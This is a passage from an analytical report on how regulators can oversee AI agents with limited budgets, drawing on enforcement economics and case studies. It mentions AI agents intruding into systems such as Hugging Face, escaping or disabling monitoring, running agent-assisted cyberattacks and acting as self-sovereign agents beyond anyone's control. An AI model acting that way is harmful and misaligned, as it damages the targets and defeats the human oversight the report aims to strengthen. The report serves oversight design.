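A lag measured from public releases also understates the time available to a regulator that can see unreleased models. In May and June, OpenAI was training the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A regulator that knew of the model's abilities then could have started warning likely targets before any comparable model was on sale. Theft would shorten that time, because a thief could publish a leading model's parameters at once. Securing those parameters is therefore a natural priority for a severity-first approach.

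### Attacks by agents outside

For most of 2026, there was little sign that agents outside current oversight were causing serious, large-scale harm. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), experts had still not seen such a rise at the start of November.

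Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using agent programs designed for security testing (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The statements from early and late November may both be right, because the first compared attacks with the growing number of weaknesses that software makers were finding, while the second concerned only AI-assisted attacks. Some attackers may have switched to AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway.

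The agency partly attributed the low cost of these attacks to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to providers' models. Nobody can withdraw an open model once it has been downloaded, but an agent that uses a reseller still runs on a provider's servers, and the provider can cut it off if it detects the reseller's account. Not all of the rise is therefore evidence of harm from ungovernable agents.

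One of the programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an October incident that compromised the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Because these attackers and their targets are serious, the NCSC's findings are better evidence for extension-first than anything involving hobbyists. The harm MJ Rathbun did to one software maintainer's reputation is small by comparison.

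Even so, the NCSC described attacks that were faster and more persistent but not new in kind. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Established security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future programs might be stealthier.

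Familiar attacks can add up to a severe risk. A thousand attacks that cost $50,000 each do $50 million of harm, which equals the expected harm from a 1% chance of a $5 billion disaster. Capable attackers also sometimes use governable agents. The espionage group described earlier relied on Claude Code, so Anthropic could still act against it.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Most of the detailed cases in this section involve OpenAI, but that does not mean its agents do the most harm. OpenAI keeps records of what its agents do, searched billions of runs for misbehaviour and published some of what it found. No one can search the activity of agents on private computers in this way. A victim may notice an intrusion without realising that an AI agent was involved, and the operator who caused it has good reason not to report it.

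This is detection bias, and it affects any comparison between the two sides of the boundary:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × probability that someone detects and discloses them.

Suppose public records contain ten incidents inside current oversight for every one outside it. If an inside incident is 20 times as likely to be recorded, twice as many incidents actually occur outside. Nobody knows the true ratio between the two recording rates, so we cannot tell from counting recorded incidents where most of the harm occurs.

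The records also omit incidents inside the boundary. OpenAI discovered several of its own cases only months later, and it failed to file the report that EU law required on the RubyGems incident. A company that looks less carefully, or publishes less, will appear safer. Discovery delays also make trends hard to read. OpenAI's cases are concentrated in May and June, which could mean that its later controls worked or that it has yet to find many of the incidents from the autumn.

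The bias is probably weaker for the gravest harms. If an agent shut down a hospital network or emptied a bank's accounts, people would notice even if they didn't know what had done it. The lack of a known disaster caused by a self-hosted agent is therefore some evidence that none has happened, although investigators might record an agent's attack as ordinary crime. It is weaker evidence about the coming year, because open-weight models are gaining abilities that such agents previously lacked.

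Some grave risks are within reach of oversight. The most capable models that outsiders have tested run on their developers' servers, and agents under developers' control have repeatedly entered real systems. Showing that these risks exceed the total from ungovernable agents would require estimates of how often those agents cause harm and how severe the harm is, which the current evidence doesn't provide. An overseer could start on those estimates by thoroughly examining a random sample of reported intrusions for signs of an AI agent. The sample would still miss intrusions that victims never noticed, but the estimates would no longer depend on which companies keep good logs and choose to publish them.

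## When does it pay to concentrate a fixed enforcement budget?

An overseer that cannot tell which agents are most dangerous may still do better by concentrating on some of them. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, show this for a population in which everyone is equally likely to break the law. An authority that spreads its effort thinly may pose too weak a threat to deter anyone.

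In their example, every taxpayer can gain $100 by falsely claiming a deduction, and the penalty is $1,000. The tax authority has enough staff to audit 6% of returns. If it picks them at random, a false claim carries an expected penalty of 0.06 × $1,000 = $60, so everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit only people whose surnames begin with A to M, half the population faces a 12% chance of an audit. The expected penalty for that half is $120, so they stop cheating. The other half now faces no audits, but they were already cheating, so the authority loses nothing by ignoring them.

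### How far to concentrate

The model behind the example looks for the level of enforcement that achieves the most per unit of effort. People differ in how much they would gain from an offence. As before, a threat deters someone whose gain, b, is no larger than the expected sanction, p × s, where p is the probability of getting caught and s is the penalty. Each offence does harm h. Deterring it benefits society by h − b, because the model also counts the offender's gain. Adding this up over everyone whom the threat deters gives the total benefit of enforcing with probability p:

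v(p) = ∫₀^(ps) (h − b) f(b) db,

where f(b) describes how common each size of gain is. Doubling p takes twice the effort, so the benefit per unit of effort is v(p)/p. The probability that maximises this ratio is p*.

In the tax example, v(p) is zero at any audit rate below 10%. At 10%, the expected penalty reaches $100 and everyone complies, because people in the model do not cheat when they would only break even. Higher rates take more staff without improving compliance, so p* is 10%, provided that a false claim does more than $100 of harm. The authority's 6% can therefore cover 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 60% of taxpayers at that rate, which is better than auditing half of them at 12%.

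In general, if spreading the budget evenly would give everyone a probability P of getting caught, and P is below p*, the authority should provide p* for a share P/p* of the population and nothing for the rest. Lando and Shavell illustrate this with a city where p* is 30%. Police who create a 25% risk in one district and a 5% risk elsewhere get less from each officer in both places than they would at 30%. If the budget can provide more than p* everywhere, everyone should face some enforcement, though it may still be better to enforce more strictly in one district than in another.

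Concentrating enforcement has no advantage when small gains from breaking the rules are by far the most common. Even a weak threat then deters many people, and each increase in the threat deters fewer than the last, so the authority should spread its effort.

The same arithmetic applies to firms that run AI agents. Suppose a regulator knows of 1,000 such firms and can inspect 40 a year. Each firm could save $20,000 a year by leaving its agent unmonitored, but would be fined $200,000 if caught. If the regulator spreads its inspections over all 1,000 firms, the expected fine is $8,000, and every firm skips the monitoring. If it announces that it will inspect only firms on a list of 400, the expected fine for those firms rises to $20,000, just enough to make them comply.

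Because the firms are identical, the model gives no basis for choosing which 400 to list. If some could do more harm than others, the regulator should list those first, which is the severity-first answer. The work each inspection takes also matters. If tracing and inspecting one anonymous operator takes as much work as inspecting 20 known firms, the regulator can inspect only two operators a year, enough to give 20 of them a 10% chance of inspection. Each operator would have to do roughly 20 times as much harm as a firm to justify the effort. But the model treats the work of finding operators as fixed, whereas extension-first aims to reduce it.

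### What the result depends on

Concentrating enforcement works only if the targets know about it. If the police patrol one highway heavily but don't reveal which, drivers will assume the same average risk on every road, and the police might as well have spread their patrols evenly. Everyone else also learns from an announcement that they are safe. That does no harm in the tax example, but if a regulator publishes a list of the 400 firms it will target, unlisted firms that had overestimated their risk could stop complying.

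Concentrating enforcement on one group also works only if its members can't easily leave it. If audits targeted certain surnames, few people would change theirs to avoid one, but an operator can switch from a supervised provider to a downloaded model much more easily.

Finally, the budget has to be fixed. In the example of the 1,000 firms, 40 inspections make 400 firms comply, and another 60 would make the remaining 600 comply at the same rate. Because the firms are identical, if the first 40 inspections prevent more harm than they cost, so will the next 60. A regulator that can buy more inspections at a constant price should therefore treat all the firms alike rather than concentrate inspections on some of them.

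Lando and Shavell expect budgets to be roughly fixed in the short run, because new staff need training and politicians limit funding. The EU's AI Office fits that description, since it is short of staff and pays poorly. For such a regulator, concentration makes sense now, but the same figures also support giving it more inspectors.

The result also applies only to threats. An inspector who finds a gap in a provider's safeguards and has it repaired prevents harm whether or not the provider feared a fine. This work has no threshold to reach, so ten such inspections at ten similar providers do about ten times as much good as one. Concentrating the budget then helps only if some providers pose more serious risks or are easier to correct. Much of what overseers can do about AI agents prevents harm directly in this way, including most of the work in the earlier example of ten inspectors reviewing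 four large companies.

### Tipping one group at a time

Under Lando and Shavell's rule, an authority with a small budget never polices some people. In 2009, the policy researchers Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer described a way to reach them, called dynamic concentration. The authority brings one group under control, then uses the effort this frees on the next.

*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post by Kleiman on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, explains the logic with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of being punished, so the expected penalty is $7.50, less than the cost of obeying. An enforcer able to punish both would make both comply, and would then have nobody to punish. The enforcer can get the same result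 without extra capacity by announcing that it will punish Al first if he breaks the rule. Al would then face a certain $15 penalty for breaking it, so he complies. Bob is now the only possible offender and would face the same certain penalty, so he complies too.

Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, sets up a larger case that shows how a whole population can tip from one state to the other. Each day 1,000 commuters choose between paying $10 to park legally and risking a $30 ticket, and a single officer can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the chance of a ticket is 10% and the expected cost is $3, so they all carry on. The tipping point is 300 offenders, where

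(100 ÷ 300) × $30 = $10.

Parking illegally becomes cheaper than paying once violations exceed that number. Either widespread violation or widespread compliance can therefore persist with the same officer and the same fine.

To get the commuters to switch from parking illegally to paying, the officer could announce that 250 particular cars will get tickets before any others. Even if all 250 owners park illegally, each has a 40% chance of a ticket and an expected cost of $12, so they start paying. The officer can then add another 250 cars to the list, and after four rounds everyone pays. A temporary increase in capacity would also work. With 334 tickets a day, the expected cost would exceed $10 for all 1,000 commuters at once, and after they had switched, 100 tickets a day would be enough to keep them paying.

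This method offers a way to move from severity-first to wider oversight without a bigger budget, but it depends on compliant people taking up little of the enforcer's time. A commuter who pays for parking doesn't need a ticket, but a regulator may have to inspect a firm just to find out whether it monitors its agents. That inspection takes just as long if the firm complies, so compliance frees up much less effort. The method suits AI oversight better where violations can be found with little effort, for instance through incident reports or automated log searches, and investigators spend most of their time following them up.

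Whom the enforcer puts first also matters. Kleiman and Kilmer's abstract, reproduced in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), makes the result conditional on offenders being "sufficiently deterrable". If Al always breaks the rule, he uses up the only punishment in every round, and Bob can break it unpunished. A regulator that prioritized anonymous operators who ignore its threats could likewise fail to deter firms that would otherwise have complied.

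Real offenders may also take time to notice that their risk has changed. Kleiman warns that a policy can therefore need more punishment at first than it will later, and an agency that judges it by early results may abandon it too soon. He recommends communicating threats directly to the people they target. The systematic review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* explains that focused deterrence, the police version of this approach, also relies on explicit warnings to its targets. A regulator can write to Airbnb, but it can reach an unknown operator only through a public notice, which the operator may not read.

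### Closer inspection for past offenders

An overseer can also choose its targets by their records. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a model to explain why firms often obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In the model, inspectors visit most firms occasionally, but they visit a target group frequently and fine its members more. A firm caught breaking the rules joins the target group and can leave only after passing an inspection.

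*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model on 114 students playing the role of firms. In the ordinary group, players faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. In the target group, the chance was 50% and the fine was 300. Complying cost 200 per round in one version of the game. After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing.

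For a player in the target group, complying for one round costs more than the expected fine of 150. But a player who keeps violating can never leave the group, while one who complies has a chance of returning to the ordinary group. Let T and O be the expected total costs, from the target and ordinary groups respectively, of complying only when targeted. If r is the chance of release after passing an inspection, then

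T = 200 + 0.9 × [0.5r × O + (1 − 0.5r) × T]

O = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 × O + 0.2 × T].

Violating in every round costs a player in the target group 150 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,500. Solving the equations gives the comparison for the two values of r in the experiment:

| Chance of release after passing | Comply only when targeted | Always violate | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 877 | 1,500 | Comply when targeted |
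| 10% | 1,737 | 1,500 | Always violate |

The prospect of release therefore makes compliance worthwhile when the fine alone would not. At a 90% chance of release, students complied 63% of the time in the target group and 11% in the ordinary group. The model predicts 100% and 0%, so the students responded to the incentives, but less strongly than predicted.

The low figure for the ordinary group shows a limit of the scheme. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) summarise Harrington's idea as giving firms a reason to invest in compliance early to get lighter treatment. In the exact model, however, the threat of joining the target group does not deter firms with moderate compliance costs. They break the rules until inspectors catch them, comply until they are released from the group, and then break the rules again. Firms always comply only if their compliance costs are no higher than the ordinary group's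 expected fine, which was just 10 in the experiment.

*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that targeting firms by their record saves no inspections if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time. Targeting does save inspections when partial compliance is enough. Friesen's own version moves firms into the target group at random and inspects only that group. This saves even more inspections, but it does not work for high compliance goals or very costly rules. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) adds that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs, and may not hold otherwise.

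*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency uses this approach, imposing high fines on repeat offenders under its air pollution rules. For AI, a regulator could inspect a developer closely after a serious incident and ease off once the developer has passed a few reviews. That might improve routine matters, such as prompt incident reporting, without using much of the budget. But it is a poor way to prevent the gravest harms, because a developer that secures its most dangerous model only after failing an inspection may already have had the model stolen.

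A record is also useful only if it stays attached to the operator. An anonymous operator can escape its record by opening a new account, whereas OpenAI would still be linked to its 2026 incidents. Harrington's scheme therefore suits governable agents. To use it on other operators, an overseer would first need a lasting identifier for them.

### Deterring a provider, an operator or nobody

The party that expects to bear a penalty for an AI agent's conduct may be its provider, its operator or nobody at all.

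Large providers are easy to identify and have money to lose. The threat of a penalty can affect decisions like OpenAI's to relax its safeguards for the test, even though OpenAI did not choose to break into Hugging Face. But the fines may be too small. Even if detection were certain, the RAISE Act's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would not persuade a company to take a precaution that cost $2 million. Lawsuits and lost customers might, but with companies this large, a regulator's power to order changes is more useful than its power to fine.

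A big enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety. An AI developer would have the same distorted incentives if it risked causing a catastrophe that cost more than the developer was worth. Liability is therefore weakest against some of the risks that a severity-first overseer cares about most, even when the company is fully subject to the law.

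Individual operators reach this point much sooner. In Shavell's smaller example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Suppose this person runs an AI agent, and $2,000 of proper supervision would reduce the chance of a $100,000 accident from 5% to 1%. The supervision prevents $4,000 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the operator is liable for any accident, supervision reduces their own expected loss by only 4% × $30,000 = $1,200, so they skip it.

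The legal rule makes some difference to which operators find supervision worthwhile. Under strict liability, an operator pays for any harm the agent causes, so in the example supervision reduces the expected loss by 4% of the operator's assets and is worthwhile for anyone with more than $50,000. Under a negligence rule, an operator who has supervised properly owes nothing, so the reduction is 5% and the threshold falls to $40,000. The operator with $30,000 skips supervision under either rule.

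An overseer can therefore trace such an operator and still have little power to deter them. Extension has other benefits, since an identified operator can switch the agent off and may fear a criminal conviction. But not every newly identified operator faces the full cost of their agent's conduct.

One of the remedies Shavell considers is compulsory insurance, which makes people pay for the expected harm in advance through their premiums. It also encourages care if the insurer can observe how careful they are, but if the insurer can't, insured people may take even less care than before. An insurer could check whether an operator had installed a spending limit, but would find it much harder to check whether someone like MJ Rathbun's operator was paying attention. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that such requirements can also shut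 out people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. The requirements also depend on the authorities being able to find those who ignore them.

Another remedy is to extend liability to someone who has more money and some control over the person causing the harm. Pommey finds that within firms, when a subordinate might be unable to pay, the best policy puts the whole penalty on the principal, the party the subordinate works for. An AI agent has no assets for a court to seize, unless it holds cryptocurrency, and its operator is the closest thing it has to a principal. If the operator can't pay either, the next candidate is the model's provider. A provider that hosts the model has both money and control. The developer of an open-weight model may have money too, but it has no control over downloaded copies. Liability could make that developer more careful about what it releases, but not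 about what any particular operator does afterwards.

An operator who can pay but whom nobody can identify poses a different problem. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from the judgment-proof one, though earlier writers had often treated the two as the same. Better tracing helps reach a defendant who has disappeared, while insurance and asset requirements do not. For deterrence, the best target for extension-first is therefore a wealthy operator in hiding.

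Partial tracing can leave an overseer with several suspects. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender who receives an unreliable signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it, and the others can attack with less fear of blame. The paper concerns cyberwarfare between states. A regulator that needs proof before fining anyone will hold back more often than a state would. Attackers could still give one another considerable cover where many operators use the same AI model and agent program, because their intrusions will look alike.

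Deterrence fails completely against a self-sovereign agent whose developer is no longer involved, because there is no one to fine or imprison. Taking the money in its wallet might stop it from paying for hosting, but that would disable the agent rather than deter it. Punishing a known creator would not stop an agent that the creator can no longer switch off, as the Tornado Cash case showed. An overseer can only prevent the creation of such agents or remove them after launch.

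## Does concentrating on the worst risks reduce harm in practice?

Inspectors, tax officials and police have all tried concentrating their effort on a few targets. Most results favour this, as long as the authority considers the harm its targets are likely to do next and not only their records. But nearly all the evidence concerns firms and people the authorities could already find, so it is more useful for running a severity-first strategy than for deciding between severity-first and extension-first.

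### Which workplaces to inspect

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, can visit fewer than 1% of them. From 1999 to 2014 it ran a programme that sent inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. Each year it listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates and, on a second list, about 7,000 with the next highest. Local offices often had too few inspectors to cover a list, so a computer chose at random which workplaces they would visit.

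*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that lottery as a natural experiment, comparing workplaces selected between 2001 and 2010 with those not selected. The sample had 16,141 cases, 13,736 of them with later injury data. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The benefit was worth about $125,000, roughly 35 times the cost of the inspection, according to figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

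These figures make the size of the effect look more certain than it is. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports the test that the researchers had specified in advance. Over four years, injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces the lottery selected, or 0.8 fewer injuries for each inspection that took place. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the funder called it "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". But an earlier study of random inspections in California found a 9.4% fall in injury rates.

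The researchers then estimated how much more OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections. They used machine learning to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection and how many an inspection would prevent. Inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as OSHA's actual inspections did. Inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Better targeting could have spared up to 16,000 workers from serious injury over the decade, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), in which the researchers describe their own findings.

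OSHA was already concentrating on dangerous workplaces. Those on its first list had an average injury rate about 5.6 times that of private employers as a whole, and those on its second list had three times that rate. The extra gain came from replacing past injury rates with a forecast, since a workplace may have fixed its problems by the time an inspector arrives. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argued earlier that ranking by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply and misses firms that under-report injuries or whose hazards have not hurt anyone badly yet.

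An AI regulator that ranked developers by their published incidents would repeat this mistake, because the developers that search hardest for incidents have the most to report. Developers would also learn to publish less.

### Why inspectors' own choices mattered in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covering 960 industrial plants according to J-PAL's publication of the same title. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group, assigning the extra visits by lottery, and compliance rose only slightly.

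The regulator concentrated its ordinary inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. In an earlier version of their paper, which drew on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, Duflo and colleagues found that the costs of regulation fell largely on extreme polluters. An additional visit was therefore unlikely to cost a moderately dirty plant much. Random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters, so the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group.

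Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would. That estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions about how plants and officials behave. The simulations also suggest that the regulator achieved this with poor information about who was polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

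The EU's AI Office probably has a similarly rough idea about the 30 or so providers it has asked for information, but it has none about people who run agents at home. If it spread its inspections to include them, it would give up the advantage Gujarat's inspectors had, and most visits would find nothing it would want to penalise.

### More staff for fewer taxpayers

In 2007 Indonesia's tax authority moved the largest corporate taxpayers in 13 regions, about 330 in each, to new offices that dealt only with them. These firms made up roughly 4% of corporate taxpayers. The new offices had four to five times as many staff per corporate taxpayer as the ordinary ones, but applied the same tax rules.

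Basri, Felix and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates*, compared the firms that moved with similar firms that stayed behind. They matched the two groups on region, income and taxes paid in 2005, then followed changes in their payments until 2011. The move increased tax payments from the affected firms by 127%, and the extra administration cost only about 1.5% of the extra revenue. To raise just the corporate income tax part of this increase through higher rates, the government would have had to add eight percentage points to the top rate for every firm.

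The assignment wasn't random, so some unmeasured difference between the groups could explain part of the gain. But the groups had followed similar trends before the move, which makes a large bias less likely. The effect was 1.5 to 2.5 times as large after six years as after two, although staffing stayed about the same. An overseer that judges a new unit on its first year could therefore underestimate its effect.

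The gain does not appear to have reduced revenue from the other firms, whose payments stayed on their earlier path. But the government spent extra money on the new offices, so the study can't show what an authority would lose by reassigning the staff who oversee everyone else, which is the choice an overseer with a fixed budget faces.

Firm size was also a good guide to how much tax was at stake, because large firms owe most of it. Size is a weaker guide to the harm an AI agent could do, because a small company can run an agent on a highly capable model. The espionage group that used Claude Code did not need a large business either.

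Enforcement based on size can also discourage growth. Ordinary Indonesian tax offices were short of staff and watched their largest firms most closely, so a firm that grew attracted more attention. Basri and colleagues cite a study of Spain in which firms clustered just below the size above which a special tax office would monitor them. AI developers have a similar reason to keep their revenue or training computation just under a legal threshold. The new Indonesian offices largely avoided the problem because they had enough staff to treat firms of all sizes about equally.

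### Pressure on repeat offenders

The US Environmental Protection Agency's heavier fines for repeat polluters appear to reduce pollution damage. Blundell and colleagues modelled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, then simulated what would happen if the agency stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. Pollution damage would rise by 164% if fines stayed constant. Preventing that increase would require raising fines by 519%.

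The data covered 107,705 plants, according to a summary by Figueiredo. A large sample makes the estimates more precise, but their accuracy still depends on whether the model correctly predicts how plants would behave under an untried policy.

In focused deterrence, police identify the gangs or individuals behind much of a city's violence, warn them that further violence will bring a concentrated response, and offer help to those who want to stop. The criminologists Anthony Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan pooled 24 evaluations of such programmes. On average, the programmes were associated with a moderate fall in crime, with a standardised effect size of about 0.38. The fall was largest for programmes aimed at gangs and smallest for those aimed at drug markets.

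None of the 24 evaluations was a randomised trial, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects. Cities tend to launch these programmes when violence is unusually high, and it may then fall for other reasons. Comparison cities help to separate the programme's effect from those other causes, but only if violence in both places would have changed in the same way without the programme. The method probably reduces violence to some degree, but the average estimate of its effect is likely too high.

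Even a strong randomised trial in one place can give a misleading result. Hawaii's HOPE programme applied Kleiman's argument that a penalty should be certain even if it is small. Judges warned probationers that every violation, such as a failed drug test, would bring a short jail stay almost at once. In a trial of 493 probationers that Kleiman and the policy researcher Angela Hawken reported in 2009, 21% of those in HOPE were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation.

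The US government then paid for a trial of the same approach in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The trial randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers to the new programme or to ordinary probation. In 2016 Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported no significant reduction in arrests, apart from a fall in drug arrests at one site. The four sites had carried out the programme well, so poor execution is not an obvious explanation.

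Judges could summon and jail the people in HOPE, but making punishment certain still did not reliably reduce arrests. Strict, predictable penalties that work on one AI developer may not work on another, so an overseer should test them on a few companies, keep a comparison group and measure whether the conduct it cares about changes.

### What happens at the bottom of the list

A regulator that concentrates on the worst risks gives other risks little attention, and it can be wrong about which ones to neglect. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, studied this problem with the four environmental regulators of the United Kingdom and Ireland. They observe that "low risk" in practice means low priority. The priority an agency gives a risk may not match how dangerous the risk is.

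Small risks can add up. A single farm that washes a little effluent from its milking parlour into a river does hardly any harm, but thousands of farms doing so can ruin the river. A regulator that scores each farm separately will give every farm a low score and can miss the total harm, which is clear if it scores the practice across all farms.

Risk is especially likely to accumulate in this way with AI agents because so many of them share software. An add-on that leaks passwords might cost each OpenClaw user $100 on average, too little to put any one user on a regulator's list. If 200,000 people install it, the loss is $20 million. A regulator would miss this risk if it ranked operators, but would find the add-on near the top if it ranked models and add-ons instead.

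Risks also change between reviews. A site may switch to more dangerous chemicals, or its managers may become complacent. Canada's banking regulator asked its supervisors to record whether each risk was rising or falling, and over what period. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, found that most risk-based systems did not track risks this way. The risk from an AI agent can change within minutes. A customer-service agent that can only look up bookings is fairly harmless until the company lets it issue refunds. An operator can replace the model behind an agent just as quickly, so an annual review could be out of date for most of the year.

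Other risks are low only because someone is controlling them. Black and Baldwin call these "net" low risks and contrast them with activities that could do little harm even without precautions. A power station with good safety systems may get a low score, but if the regulator responds by inspecting it less, those systems may deteriorate. A powerful model with working safeguards is also a net low risk. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI relaxed such safeguards for a test, and the risk rose even though the model had not changed. An overseer should therefore record what a model could do without its safeguards as well as what it does with them.

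The scores may reflect an agency's budget. Black and Baldwin note that a regulator may label only as many risks "high" as it has the resources to handle. Departments may exaggerate their own risks to attract money, and officials who don't want to intervene may understate a risk. If firms in higher risk categories pay higher fees, the agency has an incentive to put more firms there.

This objection is serious for any small AI regulator. A regulator with enough staff to supervise five developers closely might rate only five as high-risk, and its published list would then hide the staff shortage. To guard against this, it could score the risks before deciding how many cases it can handle, and publish the number of high-risk cases it could not take on.

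### Cheap checks on low priorities

Black and Baldwin recommend inexpensive monitoring of the low tier rather than equal inspection for everyone, so that the regulator notices when something in that tier becomes more dangerous. The regulator can inspect a few sites at random or use a proxy measure, such as sampling the water downstream instead of visiting each farm. Firms can also certify their own compliance, or an outside company can check them.

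England's environment regulator used the last of these for pig and poultry farms. Companies that already assessed farms for supermarkets also checked them against the regulator's criteria every year and passed on the results. The regulator then cut its own visits from two a year to one every three years. Its officials said the scheme was working well, but it had been running only since 2010, and their opinion doesn't show whether pollution fell.

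The choice of method depends on who is being overseen. Self-certification works only for firms that want to comply and know how. Black and Baldwin therefore sort cases by both type of risk and type of operator.

Regulators tried this method in a workshop exercise on septic tanks, of which England and Wales have more than 350,000. Most owners are households that rarely think about their tank and know little about maintaining it. A single tank does little damage, but together they can pollute groundwater and lakes. The regulators quickly ruled out routine inspection because there were too many tanks. They preferred to sample the water first and use the results to decide where to look more closely, alongside information campaigns and better tank designs. The exercise showed that regulators found the method usable, but not that it reduced pollution.

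Like septic tank owners, people who run AI agents at home are numerous and mostly mean no harm, and many don't know how to secure what they have installed. An overseer could likewise start with shared evidence, such as scans for exposed installations or tests of popular add-ons, before looking for individuals. The comparison doesn't hold for people who are hiding, because a tank pollutes the water around it, while an agent can do damage in another country and leave no sign of where it runs.

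Complaints are another source of information that takes little effort to collect, but Black and Baldwin warn that they work only for visible harm. People will report a river that has turned purple, but not pollution they can't see. Victims of AI agents may likewise complain about abusive posts but never notice a slow theft of data.

Random checks did little to reduce pollution in Gujarat, but they can show a regulator what its ranking has missed. Suppose a regulator picks 60 low-priority firms at random, inspects them thoroughly and finds no serious problem. If 5% of all such firms had one, the chance of this result would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the regulator can be fairly confident that the true share is below 5%. It would need about 3,000 inspections to be equally confident that the share was below one in a thousand. A modest number of random checks can therefore reveal a common weakness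 but is almost useless for finding the one firm that might cause a disaster.

### Can anyone predict which AI risks are worst?

The OSHA injury forecasts worked because serious injuries were frequent. The figures imply that the average workplace in the study would have had about 27 over five years if it had not been inspected. With that much data, the predictions explained about 70% of the variation in injuries among workplaces that OSHA had not assigned to inspection, according to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues. Some of that variation is easy to predict, because large workplaces have more injuries than small ones. Models trained only on data from before 2007 gave similar benefits on later lists, so OSHA could have used such forecasts at the time.

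Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI agents. Black and Baldwin point out that regulators cannot easily calculate reliable probabilities for rare events. In their example, Britain's financial regulator sorted firms into fifteen risk categories, yet many people concluded from the banking crisis of 2007–9 that its risk-based approach had failed to protect the public. Sorting firms so finely helps little if the regulator has misjudged a disaster that could bring down many of them together.

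An AI overseer can still measure some of what makes a disaster possible. The UK AI Security Institute's test on the Zero Energy network showed a large difference in hacking ability between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests are better at measuring how much harm a model could do than how likely that harm is. The likelihood depends on conditions an inspector can check directly: whether the agent has internet access, whether its safeguards are on, and how quickly the company would notice an escape. All three were weak points in the incidents of 2026.

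A ranking based on these conditions would be crude, but targeting doesn't require great accuracy. Suppose a regulator can inspect ten of 100 known deployments, and ten of the 100 are dangerous. Inspecting a dangerous deployment prevents $1 million of expected harm, while inspecting any other prevents $50,000.

| How the regulator chooses | Dangerous deployments inspected | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
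| At random | 1 on average | $1.45 million |
| By a ranking that is right half the time | 5 | $5.25 million |
| With perfect knowledge | 10 | $10 million |

Choosing deployments by the mediocre ranking prevents more than three times as much harm as choosing them at random. This advantage would shrink if the dangerous deployments differed less from the rest, and it would disappear if the ranking were no better than chance at identifying dangerous deployments.

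OSHA's researchers could also check their forecasts against the injuries that later occurred. An overseer of AI agents cannot wait for catastrophes to test its ranking, but it can record which companies it expects to have escapes, unauthorised access or disabled monitoring, then compare those predictions with what happens. These near misses are common enough to learn from. But they would be a misleading guide to catastrophes if the two had different causes, and nobody yet knows whether that is true for AI agents.

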